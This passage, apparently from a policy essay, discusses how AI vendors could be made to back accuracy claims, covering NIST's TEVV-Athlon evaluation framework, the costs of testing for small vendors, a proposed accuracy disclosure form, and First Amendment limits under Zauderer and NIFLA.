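NIST asks evaluators to qualify their claims. Princeton University wants NIST to go further and warn against presenting a single run as proof of reliability or assuming that a more accurate model is more consistent. Princeton also recommends publishing full records of what an agent did, because an accuracy score alone can hide errors such as wrong refunds.

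The August draft is broader. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation) describes a way for an organisation to build its own assessment out of several kinds of test. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages. An invoice buyer would go through them roughly as follows:

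1. *Articulate and organize:* decide that the aim is to avoid wrong payments, and that handwritten invoices are a particular worry.
2. *Define and construct:* choose measures, such as wrong totals and errors that reviewers miss, and the tests that will produce them.
3. *Apply and measure:* run a benchmark, a trial on the company's own invoices and a month of supervised use.
4. *Synthesize and interrogate:* work out whether the results justify paying invoices without review, and what remains untested.

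The draft has no standard list of tests or passing score. Marks, a risk consultant, thinks this is a strength because companies are good at completing checklists without learning whether they examined the right risk. Marks also highlights the draft's warning about Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure can stop being useful once people treat it as a target. For example, an invoice vendor that optimised for a published test could raise its score without improving its product.

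However, if two vendors use this flexibility to design their own assessments, a buyer can't compare the results. NIST's face tests let anyone compare two algorithms. A common core test would solve this problem for popular tasks such as reading invoice totals, and each buyer could add tests for its own needs. Marks suggests asking what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose their measures, what assumptions or limits affected the results, and what they didn't test. A small company could ask a vendor these questions without hiring a statistician.

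### Cost, vagueness and free speech

The invoice test above would take two graders about 133 hours in total at one minute an invoice, which would cost $4,000 at $30 an hour. That is a negligible expense for a vendor with thousands of customers, but a vendor with ten would have to recover $400 from each. Grading costs far more when only lawyers or doctors can do it.

Still, small vendors don't have to prove 99% reliability. They can advertise a lower figure from a smaller test, share a test set with other firms, or make no numerical claim. Exempting them from proof would be worse, because a small vendor's false figure harms its customers just as much as a large one's. It would make more sense to exempt small firms from fixed forms and outside audits while they sell low-risk products.

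If vendors had to prove reliability only on the tasks they advertise, they wouldn't have to test every possible use, but they would have a reason to keep their claims vague, as they do under the puffery exception. ICLE warns that an overbroad approach to deception could lead AI companies to give consumers less information.

One remedy would be to require anyone selling software for a named job to fill in a short form giving its accuracy on that job, the number of cases tested, the date and the tester. "Not tested" would be an acceptable answer, so the form would be little burden to an honest small vendor. A buyer who sees "not tested" beside one product and "at least 99.1% of 4,000 invoices" beside another learns something that the advertisements might not have revealed. The forms would need occasional checks, because a vendor could report the results of an easy test.

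In the United States, such a form would also have to survive a free-speech challenge. TechFreedom's *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) argues that the FTC hasn't explained how the First Amendment would let it use its deception powers against companies that steer their models' answers. But TechFreedom distinguishes this from advertising, which has less protection and which the FTC has long policed. ICLE also accepts that the government can act against false commercial claims. So neither objection applies to a rule that vendors must have evidence for a claim like "99% accurate".

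Compelled disclosure is harder to defend than a ban on false claims. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers' advertisements to mention costs clients might owe. It said states can require the disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centres put a 29-word notice in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages.

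Under those decisions, a rule could probably require vendors to state the number of test cases and the date next to any accuracy figure they choose to advertise, but probably not to include a page of warnings in every banner advertisement. Requiring the form from vendors who advertise no figure falls between these two cases, because the government would have to show that buyers are likely to be misled without it. Measures that experts dispute, such as a single score for bias or hallucinations, would be the easiest to challenge as controversial. A rule would have the best chance of being upheld if it began with tasks like invoice totals, where people can agree on what counts as an error.
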